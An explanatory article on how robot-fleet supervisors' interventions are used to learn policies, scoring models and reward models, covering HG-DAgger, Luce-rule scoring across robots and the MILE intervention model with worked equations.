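# Learning reward models from human judgements while robots are operating

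## Robots that work under human supervision

Robots that learn tasks from data still sometimes fail at them, so a human supervisor often watches one or more robots work and takes control when something goes wrong. The supervisor makes many small judgements, such as that one robot needs help more than another, that an arm is about to drop something, or that a finished job is good enough. Researchers record these judgements and fit statistical models to them. Some models predict where the supervisor will step in next. Others, called reward models, score how good a robot's behaviour is, and engineers use the scores to train the robot further.

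The supervisor is already there, so collecting their judgements takes little extra work, and the judgements concern situations that the robot actually encounters. But there are few judgements to learn from, and each one is hard to interpret because a person who takes over the controls rarely explains why.

### One arm and one peg

In an experiment from *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm with seven joints uses camera images to fit a peg into a hole of matching shape, to a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. A person watches, holding a 3D mouse that can steer the arm. When the arm goes wrong, the person takes over, steers for a few steps and gives back control.

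The *state* is the description of the robot and its surroundings that the computer receives at one moment, here mainly the camera images. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as a small movement of its hand. A *policy* is the rule a robot or person uses to choose an action in each state. The robot's policy is a neural network, which training adjusts. In an *intervention*, or takeover, the person takes control and their policy temporarily replaces the robot's.

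*Reward* is a number that expresses how good a step of behaviour is. For the peg, an engineer might give 1 when the peg slides home and 0 at every other step. In *reinforcement learning* the robot tries things out, and the training procedure changes its policy so that it collects more reward. Since nearly every step here earns nothing, the procedure also needs some way to tell a promising state from a hopeless one. That is the job of *value*, the total future reward that one can expect from a state if the robot follows a given policy afterwards. In the notation of a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

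$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^{t}\, r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An arm that holds the peg straight above the hole is in a state of high value. An arm that has wedged the peg in at an angle is in a state of low value, although neither arm has earned any reward yet. Actions have values too: $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The difference $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

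It is feasible to write the reward by hand for putting a peg in a hole. Luo and colleagues also gave the robot arm a piece of cloth to unfold, and they point out that it is very hard to write a program that computes the reward for this task. A person can see at a glance whether the cloth is coming open, which is a large part of the reason for learning rewards from human judgement.

### What the supervisor leaves behind

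A *label* is one recorded human judgement. A robot operation can produce several kinds of labels, which differ in how much work they require from the supervisor and how much we can safely conclude from them.

- Which robot the person helps. One supervisor with several robots can steer only one at a time, so each choice is also a decision to leave the others alone.
- When the person takes over, and when they hand control back.
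- What the person does while in control. These are actions, recorded step by step.
- Comparisons. The person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one.
- Verdicts. The person marks a decision as good or bad while the robot is working, or marks a whole attempt as a success or a failure once it is over.
- Silence. The person watches and does nothing.

The supervisor's silence is the most common of these signals and the easiest to overlook. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) assume that as long as the supervisor leaves the robot alone, what it is doing is good enough, even if the supervisor would have done something else. This assumption seems fair when an attentive person supervises one robot, but it is much less reliable with ten, because the supervisor may have been looking at another robot.

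Corrections also provide far more data on actions than on the human judgement behind them. At 30 commands a second, a ten-second correction contains 300 recorded actions but only one decision to step in.

### Predicting, rewarding, copying

The same log of a day's work can serve three purposes.

One approach is to predict where the supervisor's help is needed. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) first have a person monitor a few robots and repeatedly choose which one to steer. From those choices they fit a *preference model*, which predicts which option a person would favour. They then apply it to a group of robots too large for one person to monitor, where it picks the robot that the person would most likely have chosen to control. They tested this with twelve participants on a simulated navigation task. This kind of preference model, which can be called a *scoring model*,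 gives each robot's state a number for how much the supervisor would want to take over there. The scores direct the supervisor's attention and need not change how any robot behaves.

Human judgements can also supply reward. Luo and colleagues derive it directly from takeovers, giving the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, and then train the robot on these rewards with reinforcement learning. A fitted reward model also gives rewards for states that nobody has judged, but its mistakes have more serious consequences than a scoring model's. A scoring model that is wrong about a state sends the supervisor to a robot that was doing fine, whereas a reward model that overrates the same state will push the robot towards it during training.

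The remaining purpose of supervision is to supply actions for the robot to copy. The engineer keeps the supervisor's control inputs but makes little or no use of the judgement that led to them.

### Copying the supervisor

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest form of copying. A person demonstrates the task, and the training procedure fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state. The policy never copies the person perfectly, so the robot eventually drifts into a state that no demonstration covered. It makes bigger mistakes there, which take it even further from the demonstrations. In theory, the total error grows with the square of the length of the task.

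*Interactive imitation learning* addresses this problem by collecting the person's actions in the states the robot reaches. The founding method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation", 2011), runs the robot's policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state it visits, adds those actions to the training data, retrains the policy, and repeats. The harm from the robot's mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

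DAgger is awkward for human experts, though. In one version, the person names actions that the robot never carries out. In another, a weighted random choice at every time step decides whether the person's action or the robot's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this second arrangement spoils the labels because control switches back and forth and the robot seems to respond late, so people overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate. The policy then learns from behaviour that the expert would never show with normal control of the robot.

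Their remedy, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, leaves the switching to the person. The robot runs its current policy until the supervisor thinks that it has entered an unsafe state. The supervisor takes over, has sole control for as long as they like, brings the robot back to safety and hands it back. Only the actions from those stretches enter the training set. In symbols, round $i$ adds

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(s_t, a_t^{\text{human}}) : \text{the supervisor is in control at step } t\},$$

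and the next policy is the one that best reproduces all the pairs gathered so far, including an initial batch of ordinary demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method began with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions and refined it over five rounds of about 2,000 more actions each. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues say the on-vehicle data are too limited to carry much statistical weight. The simulated runs are better evidence, and HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in them. DAgger became unstable in the later simulated rounds as the robot's share of control grew, as one would expect if switching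 control back and forth degrades the labels.

Copying the supervisor's actions requires no model of human judgement, which is a strong argument for it when an engineer needs a working robot soon. It doesn't matter whether the supervisor stepped in out of caution, boredom or real alarm, or whether they would have done the same yesterday. The method requires only that the actions are worth copying and that the supervisor can spot trouble in time to react.

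Copying human interventions has a drawback, which Luo and colleagues illustrate with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation. Spencer and colleagues likewise object that HG-DAgger teaches the robot to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them. The interventions may also not be worth copying, since Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) report in *Q-OIL* that human corrections are often poor.

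Even HG-DAgger, which was designed to copy actions, makes some use of when people take over. The robot's policy is a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues record the uncertainty at each takeover and average the last quarter of the readings to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started from states below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it. The timing of the takeovers therefore helped predict where the finished policy would fail.

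### Copying in use in 2026

HG-DAgger is still in use. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it to groups of two-armed robots learning five jobs: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. They first trained a policy for each job on demonstrations. The robots then worked in parallel while operators watched and took over where necessary, and all the corrections for a job were used to train one shared policy. On two test robots that had contributed no data, average success over the five jobs rose from 36.3% to 81.0%.

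Training used a stretch of actions, typically a full second long, as a target to copy only if a human had supplied every action in it. It also skipped the first moments after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. In the successful runs collected at this stage, humans controlled the robot for between 40% and 75% of the recorded frames, depending on the job.

Variety among robots also mattered. With corrections from a single robot, success at the charger task fell from 15.8% to 0.8%, while with four robots it reached 59.2%. Yu and colleagues suspect that a policy corrected on one robot becomes fitted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But more robots did not always help. Success at stool assembly was 80% with four robots and with eight, but 63.3% with sixteen. One explanation they offer is that people can watch and correct only a limited number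 of robots.

Partly for that reason, they changed the kind of judgement they asked for. In the study's main run, 96 robots packed phones without any takeovers. Operators monitored safety, reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy learned by copying the robots' own successful attempts, with extra weight on the parts that resembled the lead-up to a failure. Success at packing rose from 79.2%, the level reached with corrections, to 98.3%. Takeovers had produced a decent starting policy, and labels that took much less effort were enough to improve it further. Six people who steered the robots by hand managed 75% on the same job, with individual scores from 25% to 95%, so it probably matters a good deal whose corrections a policy copies.

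In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks and used reinforcement learning to train a single shared policy on both the robots' own attempts and the human interventions. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%.

### One takeover, several meanings

Researchers in this field agree that an intervention carries information, but they disagree about what that information is. For example, a person might take over after the arm brings the peg to the hole, tilts it, and pushes for three seconds without effect.

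Kelly and colleagues take the takeover to mean that the arm had left the region the person considers safe, and the actions that follow show what to do there. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, see a bottleneck, a narrow part of the task that the robot has difficulty getting into. People tend to step in there and hand back control once the robot is through, so the takeover shows both where the task is hard and how to get past the hard part. Luo and colleagues blame the step just before the takeover, while Spencer and colleagues blame the last stretch before it and count everything earlier as good enough. If the person had been supervising other robots too, Swamy and colleagues would take the choice as a sign that this arm was more worth helping than the rest. Teegavarapu and colleagues would say that the arm had stopped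 making progress and that no single step was at fault.

The same few seconds get different labels under these readings. Spencer and colleagues treat the approach to the hole as good behaviour, Luo and colleagues give it a neutral 0, and HG-DAgger leaves it out of the training set. Luo and colleagues penalise only one of the dozens of nearly identical steps in the three seconds of useless pushing. Reinforcement learning can pass some of that penalty back to earlier steps, but whether it reaches the right ones depends on why the person took over when they did. Each reading also implies takeovers at different moments, so records of real supervisors can help to decide between them.

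## Treating interventions as choices between robots

A supervisor with four robots and one set of controls can help only one robot at a time. Swamy and colleagues use this limit to interpret interventions. They assume that the person has a *scoring function*, $\phi$, which gives each robot's state a number for how useful it would be to take control there, and that the person tends to help the robot with the highest number. Steering one robot is then evidence that its score was higher than the other three at that moment, but it doesn't show whether the four scores were high or low overall.

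A scoring model fitted to the person's choices in a small fleet is an estimate of $\phi$. In a larger fleet, a computer uses this model to score every robot and connects the person to the one with the highest score.

### From scores to probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model has to allow for choices that go against the scores. Swamy and colleagues use a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. With $n$ robots in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability that the person picks robot $i$ is

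$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\phi(s_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\phi(s_j)}}.$$

The exponentials keep every term positive and make each extra point of score multiply a robot's odds against any other robot by $e$ (about 2.72). Economists call this formula the "multinomial logit", as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024).

One way to justify the exponentials is to assume that the person misjudges each robot's score by some random amount and then picks the robot that looks neediest. If the errors are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choices follow Luce's formula exactly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this for two options, where the options are answers written by a language model and the errors are the biases of the people who judge them.

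With only two robots, Luce's rule reduces to

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2))}}.$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Statisticians use it to rank players from match results, and researchers also fit it to comparisons between two recorded stretches of robot behaviour. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that the first option wins is the difference between the two options' scores (*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, 2022).

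In Luce's rule, the odds between any two robots depend only on their own two scores. Adding a third robot lowers both of their probabilities by the same proportion. This makes it possible to move to a larger fleet, since going from four robots to twelve adds eight terms to the sum in the denominator and leaves $\phi$ unchanged. Swamy and colleagues also assume that a robot's score depends only on its own state. If it also depended on what the other robots were doing, the model would have to learn about combinations of states, and a large fleet has far too many of those.

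### Fitting the scores to recorded choices

Suppose three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the model gives the robots probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In practice the engineer has the choices and needs the scores. The usual method is to look for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable, or equivalently to minimise the *negative log-likelihood*. For each record, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the robot the person actually chose. Summed over all the records, it comes to

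$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{t} \left[ -\phi_\theta\!\left(s^t_{c_t}\right) + \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\phi_\theta\left(s^t_j\right)} \right],$$

where $c_t$ is the robot that the person chose at time $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the neural network that computes the scores. The first term rewards a high score for the chosen robot, and the second penalises high scores for any robot. The total is therefore small only if the chosen robots stand out from the others.

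Suppose the person helped the second robot, which had a probability of 0.245. The loss for this record is $-\ln 0.245 = 1.41$, compared with 0.41 if they had helped the first. To reduce the loss, training raises the chosen robot's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other robot's score in proportion to that robot's probability. The table shows one full-sized step.

| Robot | Score before | Probability before | Change | Score after | Probability after |
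|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| 2 (chosen) | 1 | 0.24 | +0.76 | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The loss for this record drops to 0.60. Most of the downward correction applies to the first robot's score, because that high score was the main reason the choice looked unlikely.

Real training takes much smaller steps than this because one surprising choice is weak evidence that the original scores are wrong. Even if they were right, the person would help the second robot about a quarter of the time. Over many records, the upward and downward adjustments cancel out once the predicted probabilities match how often the person makes each choice.

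Training adjusts the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so raising the second robot's score also raises the scores of similar states. A limited number of choices can therefore teach the network to score states that never appeared in the log. Swamy and colleagues used a network that is very small by current standards, with two layers of 32 units each.

### The robot that came second

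Swamy and colleagues object to a more obvious use of the same log, which is to train a classifier to predict, for each robot separately, whether the person intervened. The predicted probability is then $1/(1+e^{-\phi(s)})$, which depends only on that robot's score. They argue that the "no" labels are unreliable, because a person with one set of controls may have badly wanted to help a second robot, but the log contains the same "no" for it as for a robot that was doing fine.

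Suppose one warehouse robot is rolling towards a staircase, with a score of 9, another is wedged under a shelf, with a score of 5, and a third is working normally, with a score of 0. The supervisor rushes to the staircase. The classifier's training then lowers the wedged robot's score with a gradient of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, because the robot is labelled "no" when a score of 5 predicts "yes". Under Luce's rule the gradient is 0.02, because the scores already made the supervisor likely to choose the robot near the stairs over the wedged one.

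But mislabelled robots don't necessarily ruin a classifier. According to Sun and colleagues, a classifier trained on the winners and losers of comparisons estimates how often an option wins against randomly drawn rivals. Options with higher scores win more often, so with enough data the classifier can still put the options in the right order, which is all a computer needs to choose a robot. Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in over 12,000 runs on language-model answers, using an existing reward model in place of human judges. The classifiers did better overall and handled wrong labels better, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

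Whether the rivals are random matters a great deal, and in a robot fleet they may not be. Robots that set off together may well reach the difficult part of the job together. If half the records show four robots in an easy corridor and the other half show four robots beside a hazard, the supervisor still has to pick one robot each time. A quarter of the robots in each place therefore get a "yes", and the classifier scores the corridor as needing as much help as the hazard. Under Luce's rule, such records have no effect, because the four scores are equal and the updates cancel. The difference in need is learned from records in which one robot is in the corridor while another is beside the hazard.

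A classifier may do badly on fleet data either because it has too few records to average out the misleading labels or because several robots get into trouble at the same time. Swamy and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two causes, but they do show that the damage to performance can be large.

### From four robots to twelve

The main test is a navigation task built on the video game Doom. A robot has to cross three linked rooms to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and picking up health packs. Its state is four numbers: two for its position, one for the direction it faces and one for its health.

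For the first experiment Swamy and colleagues simulated the supervisor, so that they would know the true scores. They used reinforcement learning to train a capable policy $\pi_H$ to play the part of the human, and gave it a weaker robot policy $\pi_R$ to supervise. The true score of a state was

$$\phi(s) = V^{\pi_H}(s) - V^{\pi_R}(s),$$

the extra future reward to expect if the supervisor's policy runs from that state onwards in place of the robot's. By this measure a robot in trouble doesn't always deserve help. If the supervisor could not rescue it either, the difference is small, and their time is better spent elsewhere.

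A Luce model fitted to choices made in a fleet of four robots was then applied to a fleet of twelve, where it picked the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time. A yes/no classifier fitted to the same choices did so 32% of the time, and picking at random would succeed about 8% of the time. Over 250 trials, the fleet collected more reward with the Luce model than with the classifier, and only slightly less than with the true scores.

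The classifier did four times as well as chance, which fits Sun and colleagues' point that misleading labels still carry information about the order. But the gap between 32% and 79% is large, and only the assumption about how scores lead to choices differed, since the log and the kind of scoring function were the same.

Swamy and colleagues programmed the simulated supervisor to choose according to a scoring function. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover such a function from choices in a small fleet and use it in one three times the size, but it can't show that people choose this way.

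### Twelve people and a few small robots

The experiment had twelve human participants. Each person first steered a single robot for ten episodes, and the robots' policy learned to imitate them. The person then managed four robots, choosing which one to steer, and these choices trained a separate scoring model for each person. Finally, they managed twelve robots under two conditions. In one they chose the robot themselves, and in the other the computer switched them to the highest-scoring robot every 15 time steps.

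The teams earned significantly more reward when the model chose ($p < 0.001$). The scoring models also differed between people in ways that made sense. One gave its highest scores to positions near the goal, where the robot policy that participant trained could not finish the task. Another gave high scores to positions near the health packs, where the policies that imitated that participant tended to fail.

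In an earlier pilot, the screen highlighted the recommended robot but left the decision to the person. This tended to confuse people, who preferred to be switched automatically.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the quality of the scores. Automatic switching spares a person from scanning twelve views, which might help even if the choice of robot were mediocre. A further condition that used the yes/no classifier or a simple rule for switching would have separated the two effects. Without it, the evidence for relative scoring over the classifier comes from the simulated supervisor. The human study supports the broader claim that a model of a person's choices can help that person manage a bigger fleet.

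The participants' own opinions were mixed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how easy it was to guide the robots at 4.50 with the model's help and 2.92 without it. They also felt more successful with help, rating their success at 3.92 compared with 2.25 without it. But after they saw how much reward they had earned, their success ratings changed to 3.25 with help and 2.92 without, and the difference was no longer significant.

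Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the robots would learn more, since a supervisor who spends their time where the robots struggle should produce more useful demonstrations. With the simulated supervisor, a policy retrained on demonstrations gathered with the Luce model's help did better than one retrained on those gathered with the classifier's. With real people, the retrained policy improved only slightly, and the difference could easily have been due to chance ($p = 0.59$). Swamy and colleagues suggest that switching every 15 steps was too infrequent to collect enough informative demonstrations. That may be right, but so far the evidence from people supports using the model to direct attention and gives little reason to expect faster learning.

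A small hardware demonstration used JetBots, which are wheeled robots, driving laps around buckets. One of the paper's authors acted as the supervisor and supplied 2,000 demonstrated actions to train the robots' policy and 1,300 choices between two robots to train the scoring model. The supervisor then managed three robots, and in one condition the model switched the supervisor between them every five seconds. Across five one-minute trials, the fleet did better with the model than without it. The model gave high scores to states near the buckets, at the edge of the track and in a corner where the robot tended to get stuck, the places where the supervisor had stepped in most.

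The 1,300 recorded choices probably overstate how many judgements the model learned from. The log has one record for every time step, so a person who steers one robot for 50 steps adds 50 records, though they may have made only one decision. Some records may not reflect a decision, because someone busy steering one robot past a bucket is not considering whether the other needs help.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, raise a related objection. They describe Swamy and colleagues' study as the closest work to their own, but argue that even four robots can be difficult for one person to monitor and control at the same time. Swamy and colleagues' method assumes that choices in the small fleet are well informed. If the supervisor never noticed the robot in the worst trouble, their choice to help another is still recorded as a preference. A fleet of two makes such oversights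 less likely, but each choice provides less information, because it ranks the chosen robot above only one other instead of three.

### When several robots are in the same trouble

Luce's rule is known to predict choices poorly when options closely resemble each other, as they often will in a fleet of identical robots doing the same job. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues demonstrated this in *LESS is More* (2020) with routes across a grid. They asked people online to choose between two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 people saw the same two routes plus two more that also went right. Luce's rule treats these as four separate options and predicts that only 23% will go left, but 41% did. Most people seem to have chosen a side first and then a route.

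Something similar could distort a scoring model. Suppose one robot has lost its way and three others are stuck in the same corner, and the supervisor considers all four equally worth helping. If the supervisor thinks of this as two problems, they will help the lost robot half the time, whereas Luce's rule with equal scores would predict a quarter. To fit these choices, training has to raise the lost robot's score above the others by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. In the larger fleet, the computer would then send the supervisor to lost robots ahead of stuck ones.

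Bobu and colleagues correct for this by giving an option less weight the more similar options surround it. Their model predicted that 47.5% of the second group would go left, which was statistically compatible with the 41% observed. Fleet supervisors may be less prone to the effect than people choosing a route, because all three right-hand routes lead to the same goal, whereas freeing one stuck robot leaves the other two in the corner.

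### A ranking with no zero

A more basic limit is that the logged choices between robots determine the scores only up to an added constant. If we add 100 to every score, each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. This is also why the changes in the worked example add up to zero.

For ranking a fleet the constant makes no difference, but it becomes important as soon as someone asks whether a robot needs help at all. With a single robot, Luce's rule gives

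$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\phi(s_1)}}{e^{\phi(s_1)}} = 1,$$

whatever the score. In a larger fleet the computer will always find a robot with the highest score and send the supervisor to it, even if all twelve are doing well. Swamy and colleagues' set-up hides the problem because the person is always in control of one of the robots, so the question of whether to help anyone never comes up.

The true score in their simulation, $V^{\pi_H}(s) - V^{\pi_R}(s)$, is positive when the supervisor would do better than the robot and negative when they would do worse, but choices between robots don't reveal where zero is. The gaps between fitted scores are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how consistent the supervisor is. If a supervisor nearly always picks one kind of state over another, the two scores will be far apart, even if the benefit of helping is only slightly greater in the first.

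One way to restore the zero is to let the supervisor choose nobody, and to treat this as an extra option with a score fixed at 0:

$$P(\text{nobody}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\phi(s_j)}}.$$

With robot scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the supervisor helps no robot is 8%. If all three scores drop by 3 points, the odds between the robots don't change, but the chance of helping none rises to 64%, so the overall level of the scores now affects what appears in the log. This option is hard to record accurately, because an idle supervisor may have judged that every robot was fine or may not have been watching.

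Hoque and colleagues instead give each robot a priority on an absolute scale from the start, without using human choices. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. Their preferred version bases the priority on whether the robot has stopped and needs a physical reset, how uncertain its policy is about what to do, and how likely it is to get into a state that requires a reset. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, which were also computer programs, this version earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervision as the alternatives.

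The advantage was small when two real people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks. One likely reason, according to Hoque and colleagues, is that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a policy that imitates them can be very uncertain even when any of those actions would work. High uncertainty therefore doesn't always mean that the robot needs a human, and a model fitted to the supervisor's own choices might learn to tell when it does.

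Yes/no prediction is also used today. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve real robots doing laboratory jobs such as moving test tubes between racks. One person walked among the robots and used a portable keyboard to flag those that needed help. The other steered the flagged robots remotely with a virtual-reality interface. A model trained on the moments when the first person flagged a robot as "yes" examples, and on ordinary autonomous running as "no" examples, could then flag robots as well.

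The division of labour probably makes these labels more trustworthy, although Swamy and colleagues' argument implies that they should be misleading. Pressing a key takes a moment, so a person can flag one robot and then another straight afterwards, whereas someone with a single set of controls has to give up the second robot to help the first. The person flagging can still overlook a robot. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks, but those figures reflect the whole training system and don't isolate the accuracy of the flags.

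*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies how a single robot exploring a tunnel should decide whether to call its supervisor. It frames the decision in a way that resembles the true score in Swamy and colleagues' simulation. The network that makes the decision also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much would follow if a person stepped in. The learned policy explored more efficiently and produced fewer unnecessary alerts than a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground for 10 seconds.

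Jiang and colleagues get their absolute scale by measuring progress directly, as the area the robot has newly explored. That works for exploration, but folding shirts would need a different measure. Swamy and colleagues use the supervisor's choices instead of such a measure, which is the main attraction of their approach. A system could use an absolute score to decide whether any robot needs help and a relative score to decide which robot gets it first.

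Even a perfect ranking of the robots at the present moment can lead to poor use of a supervisor's time, because some robots take much longer to rescue than others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes several methods that plan further ahead. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) treat the robots as a "restless bandit", a mathematical problem in which someone can attend to only a few processes at once while the rest keep changing. Cai and colleagues (2022) draw up a schedule from known completion times with and without human help. Planning this way requires knowing much more about the task than which robot the supervisor tends to pick.

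### A bigger fleet, but the same task

The move from four robots to twelve tests generalisation in a limited way, because the scoring model had to rank more robots at once but didn't have to score unfamiliar situations. The twelve robots had the same policy as the four and crossed the same rooms, and the same four numbers described their states. The hardware demonstration likewise added a third robot to a track that the model already covered.

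With so few numbers as input, a scoring model can do well by learning where trouble happens. A high score near the goal is useful as long as the goal stays in place. If someone moved the goal to another room, the model would keep sending the supervisor to the old location, because nothing in its input describes what a goal or a hazard looks like. The same is true of the corner where the JetBots got stuck.

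The scores also depend on the robots' current weaknesses. The participant whose model gave higher scores to positions near the goal had good reason to step in there, because that policy couldn't finish the task. If retraining fixed this, the old scores would still direct the supervisor there unnecessarily. The engineer would have to collect new choices after each substantial improvement in the policy. Swamy and colleagues add that supervisors may also behave differently as the fleet grows.

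They also concede that for complex real-world tasks, the scoring model may be as hard to learn as the supervisor's own policy. If so, it might be better to copy the supervisor's actions instead, although scores could still help decide which states the supervisor should demonstrate. Four numbers and a small network were enough for the Doom task, but a robot that folds laundry from camera images would need a model that can recognise a hopeless tangle in a shirt it has never seen. Choices between robots provide very little information for learning to do that.

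## Treating an intervention as a comparison with what the robot would have done

A supervisor with only one robot can still choose between letting it carry on and taking over. On one account, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and step in when their own action looks clearly better. On this account, the benefit of stepping in has a zero point, which choices between robots don't provide. It is zero when the supervisor can't improve on what the robot is about to do.

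*MILE*, short for "model-based intervention learning" (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), turns this idea into a formula. Its example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Most people would take over because they predict that the robot will hit the jar and break it. They would be less likely to take over if the jar were plastic, because hitting it would do less harm. USC, the researchers' university, describes the result as a preference problem, in which the person steps in if they prefer their own policy to the robot's.

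### Two policies and a cost

The model starts with the *human policy*, $\pi_h$, which describes what the supervisor would do in each state if they were in control. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor is good at the task but not perfect, and use the same exponential formula as Luce's rule, with actions in place of robots:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$.

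The supervisor also has a *mental model* of the robot, $\hat\pi$, which gives the probability they assign to each action the robot might take next. The formula uses this belief instead of the robot's real policy because the supervisor has to decide whether to intervene before the robot acts, and a robot that moves several times a second can't ask for approval each time.

Finally, taking over requires effort, which the model represents as a cost, $c$. If the supervisor's own action would be $a$, they intervene with probability

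$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big).$$

The first two terms are the gap in value between the supervisor's action and the action they expect from the robot. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This is a *probit* model, which describes a person who misjudges the gap by a random, normally distributed amount and steps in whenever the gap seems larger than $c$.

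Since nobody knows for certain what the supervisor would have done, the full model averages over their possible actions:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\; \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big).$$

### The jars in numbers

Suppose $c = 1$, steering round the glass jar is worth 2 more than carrying straight on, and steering round the plastic jar is worth 0.5 more. The table shows the probability that a supervisor who would steer round the jar takes over.

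| Jar | What the supervisor expects the robot to do | Value gap | Gap minus cost | Probability of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Carry straight on | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Plastic | Carry straight on | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| Glass | Steer round it, with a probability of 75% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 |

The full model also allows that the supervisor might have carried straight on too, in which case they would gain nothing by taking over. Averaging over both possibilities lowers the probability to 0.76 in the first row and 0.25 in the second.

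The last two rows of the table give the same probability, one because little is at stake and the other because the supervisor trusts the robot. Records of when someone took over aren't enough to tell these cases apart, which makes the model harder to fit.

### Fitting both policies at once

The values $Q$ are unknown, and learning them would normally require a reward. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this by using a property of the exponential formula. The sum in the denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

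$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Differences in log-probability can therefore replace differences in value throughout the model, leaving only the human policy and the mental model to learn, both of which are neural networks. The human policy network starts as a copy of the robot's current policy and, after training, becomes the robot's new policy. The mental model is needed only to explain when the supervisor stepped in, so the engineer discards it after training.

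Training minimises the average of two losses. The first measures how well the model predicts takeovers:

$$J_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\nu_i \ln \hat\nu_i + (1-\nu_i)\ln(1-\hat\nu_i)\Big],$$

where $\nu_i$ is 1 if the supervisor intervened at step $i$ and 0 if they didn't, and $\hat\nu_i$ is the predicted probability. The second loss, $J_2$, is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions the supervisor took while in control, which is ordinary copying. $J_1$ adjusts both networks, whereas $J_2$ adjusts only the policy.

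$J_1$ also uses silence as a label. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.84 that the supervisor would intervene, and the supervisor did nothing. The loss for that step is $-\ln(1 - 0.84)$, or about 1.84, compared with 0.37 if the model had predicted 0.31. Training reduces this loss by shrinking the gap between the supervisor's action and the one they expected from the robot. Silence therefore counts as evidence that the expected action was good enough that taking over wasn't worth the effort. This is a weaker claim than the one behind Mandlekar and colleagues' method, which uses the robot's actions during silent stretches as targets to copy.

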